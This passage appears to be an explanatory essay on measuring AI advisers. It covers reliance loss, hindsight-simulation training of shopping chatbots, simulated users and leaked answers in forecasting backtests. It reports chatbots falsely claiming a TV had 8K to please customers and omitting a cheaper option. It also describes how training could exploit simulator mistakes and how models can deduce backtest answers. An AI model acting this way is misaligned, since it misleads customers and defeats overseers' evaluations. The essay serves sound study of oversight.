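But evaluators must choose their estimates before they see the hands. To show what could go wrong otherwise, Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates to the Pluribus data afterwards. With one set of estimates, every player seemed to win about two big blinds a hand, twenty times what poker players call an immense rate. The players cannot all have won, since one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, Kim and Sandholm could make the data appear to show that the same player had won or had lost. An overseer who adjusts an adviser's record for bad luck should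 therefore fix the method of adjustment in advance.

Adjusting a basketball result for the opponents' free throws is a rougher version of the same idea, and it works because players' usual free-throw success rates are known. A hospital can't calculate how lucky a patient was to recover as precisely as one can calculate luck with a deck of 52 cards. It can estimate that luck with a statistical model of risk, but the correction will be biased if the model's probabilities are wrong.

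### Laboratory tasks with known answers

Researchers can also score every option by asking participants questions with known answers. A participant's decision doesn't change whether a hotel review is fake, so researchers can score both the participant's own judgement and the AI's recommendation.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to separate two reasons people use an AI poorly. They may follow it too often or too rarely, or in the wrong cases.

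Suppose each of 100 photographs shows either a dog or a wolf, and a participant and an AI disagree about every photograph, so one of the two is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 sharp photographs and 25% of the 40 blurred ones. The participant follows the AI on 50 of the sharp photographs and 20 of the blurred ones.

| Way of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the participant's answer | 42 |
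| Always follow the AI | 58 |
| Follow the AI on sharp photographs only | 78 |
| Follow the AI 70 times, in the best cases for it | 73 |
| What the participant did | 62 |

Guo and colleagues call the score of the better fixed policy, 58, the *rational baseline*, and 78 the *rational benchmark*. The participant scores 62, which is 16 short of the benchmark. The *reliance loss*, from following the AI 70 times instead of 60, is 5 of these points (78 − 73). The *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong photographs, is the other 11 (73 − 62). Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 20-point gap between baseline and benchmark, giving 25% and 55%. In this example, teaching the participant to notice blur would help more than telling them to trust the AI less.

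Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed it too often, but found that this did little harm. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from human judgement.

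The benchmark can be too demanding. If every case is different, a benchmark calculated from the results can consist of whichever answers turned out to be right, and people then score badly for failing to foresee what nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues treat that version as an upper bound. They checked their conclusions against a lower bound, which uses one policy for each group of similar cases.

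### Training on simulated hindsight

An overseer who can simulate results can also use them to train an adviser. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with shopping chatbots. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the feedback until the customer has seen a simulated result:

1. A customer, played by an AI model, asks a chatbot about three products whose details the customer can't see.
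2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. The model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether a television has the required resolution.
4. The customer compares this chatbot's service with another's, and training strengthens the behaviour the customer preferred.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on feedback given immediately after the conversation. They scored each customer's decision as −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

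One chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. Training it on simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the purchase score to 0.18. One customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that a $1,010 set had it, although the listing didn't specify the resolution. The one trained on hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that had it.

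Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor measure of the quality of advice, at least when customers can't check the chatbot's claims.

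Farquhar and colleagues warn that basing approval on simulated outcomes could bring back the manipulation that their method removes. In Liang and colleagues' method, the simulator can work without seeing the conversation, and they argue that a chatbot therefore gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic. That seems right about persuasion, but a chatbot can still gain from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator always predicts that extended warranties pay for themselves, training will favour a chatbot that recommends them. If the chatbot and the simulator are copies of one model, they may share this mistake, and feedback from simulated customers will not reveal it.

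When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model as the simulator, the purchase score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But their shop had a table listing every product's features, which a simulator of careers or illnesses would lack.

Liang and colleagues' method also failed in an example where a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. The simulation showed only the result of the chosen product, so it did not reveal that the customer had overpaid by $180. They also tested a version that revealed the full information. This brought satisfaction and purchase scores closer together, but it requires a simulator that can score every option.

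### When simulated people differ from real ones

Most advice works only through what people do with it, so a simulator has to predict their behaviour too. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios, and most of them used one of three language models for help. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

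Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the people and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users. One likely reason is that real people leave out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The three models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer would need to test them with real users to find out.

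*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations with verified purchase records. After a sales pitch, simulated customers went on deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy, so a sales adviser trained on it would learn little about when pressure drives customers away.

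A simulation can reproduce people's answers well and still get the effect of advice wrong. If 50% of people act without a message and 53% act with it, a simulation that predicts 52% without it and 51% with it is close on both counts but has the effect backwards. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in experiments on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers about as well as ordinary statistical models did, but their errors about the messages' effects were around 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the statistical models. Choosing the prompt that best matched people's answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the size of these errors may not apply to current ones,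 but the general warning should still apply.

Simulations can also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, simulations gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. This is a particular danger when simulating advice, which often has little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), AI advisers gave people more facts and reasons than human advisers, but people donated similar amounts after AI advice, human advice or no advice.

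Randomly assigning simulated users to different advisers doesn't solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such an experiment is really an observational study. If the researcher doesn't specify a simulated user's income or religion, the model simulating the user may in effect fill them in differently depending on the adviser. The two groups then contain different kinds of people, which random assignment normally prevents.

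### Backtests in which the model knows the result

An overseer can also test an AI adviser on past events instead of in a simulation. In a *backtest*, the AI forecasts these events as if from an earlier date, and the overseer compares the forecasts with what happened. This takes hours instead of years, but the AI may already have access to the outcomes.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways that tests of AI forecasting can leak the answers. The question itself may reveal the answer. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. An AI that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have marked "yes" as correct. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, were trivial for reasons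 like this. Search engines can also reveal later information, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" using only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A small leak of information about the outcome can make a forecaster look much more accurate. Suppose an honest forecast gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, so the squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that, in general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error.

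The usual check for a leak is whether a model does better on events from before its training data ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five models only on questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because they knew more about the period just before those events. To measure a leak, an overseer needs other evidence, such as a comparison with a second model that can't have seen the answers, or a sudden change in accuracy exactly where the training data ends.

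Even without leaks, a backtest can score only recorded results. It can score advice to a small investor, because stock exchanges publish the price of every share, including those the investor didn't buy, and a small purchase barely moves the price. But it can't score advice against a merger that went ahead, since nobody knows how the companies would have done apart. Off-policy evaluation could help if similar companies had stayed apart, but not if nobody had tried the option before.

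A simulator will produce a figure even for a new option. An overseer can first test the simulator by having it predict the results of randomised trials before publication. If it predicts twenty drug trials well, that is a reason to trust it about a similar drug, but a much weaker reason to trust it about a kind of treatment that none of those trials included.
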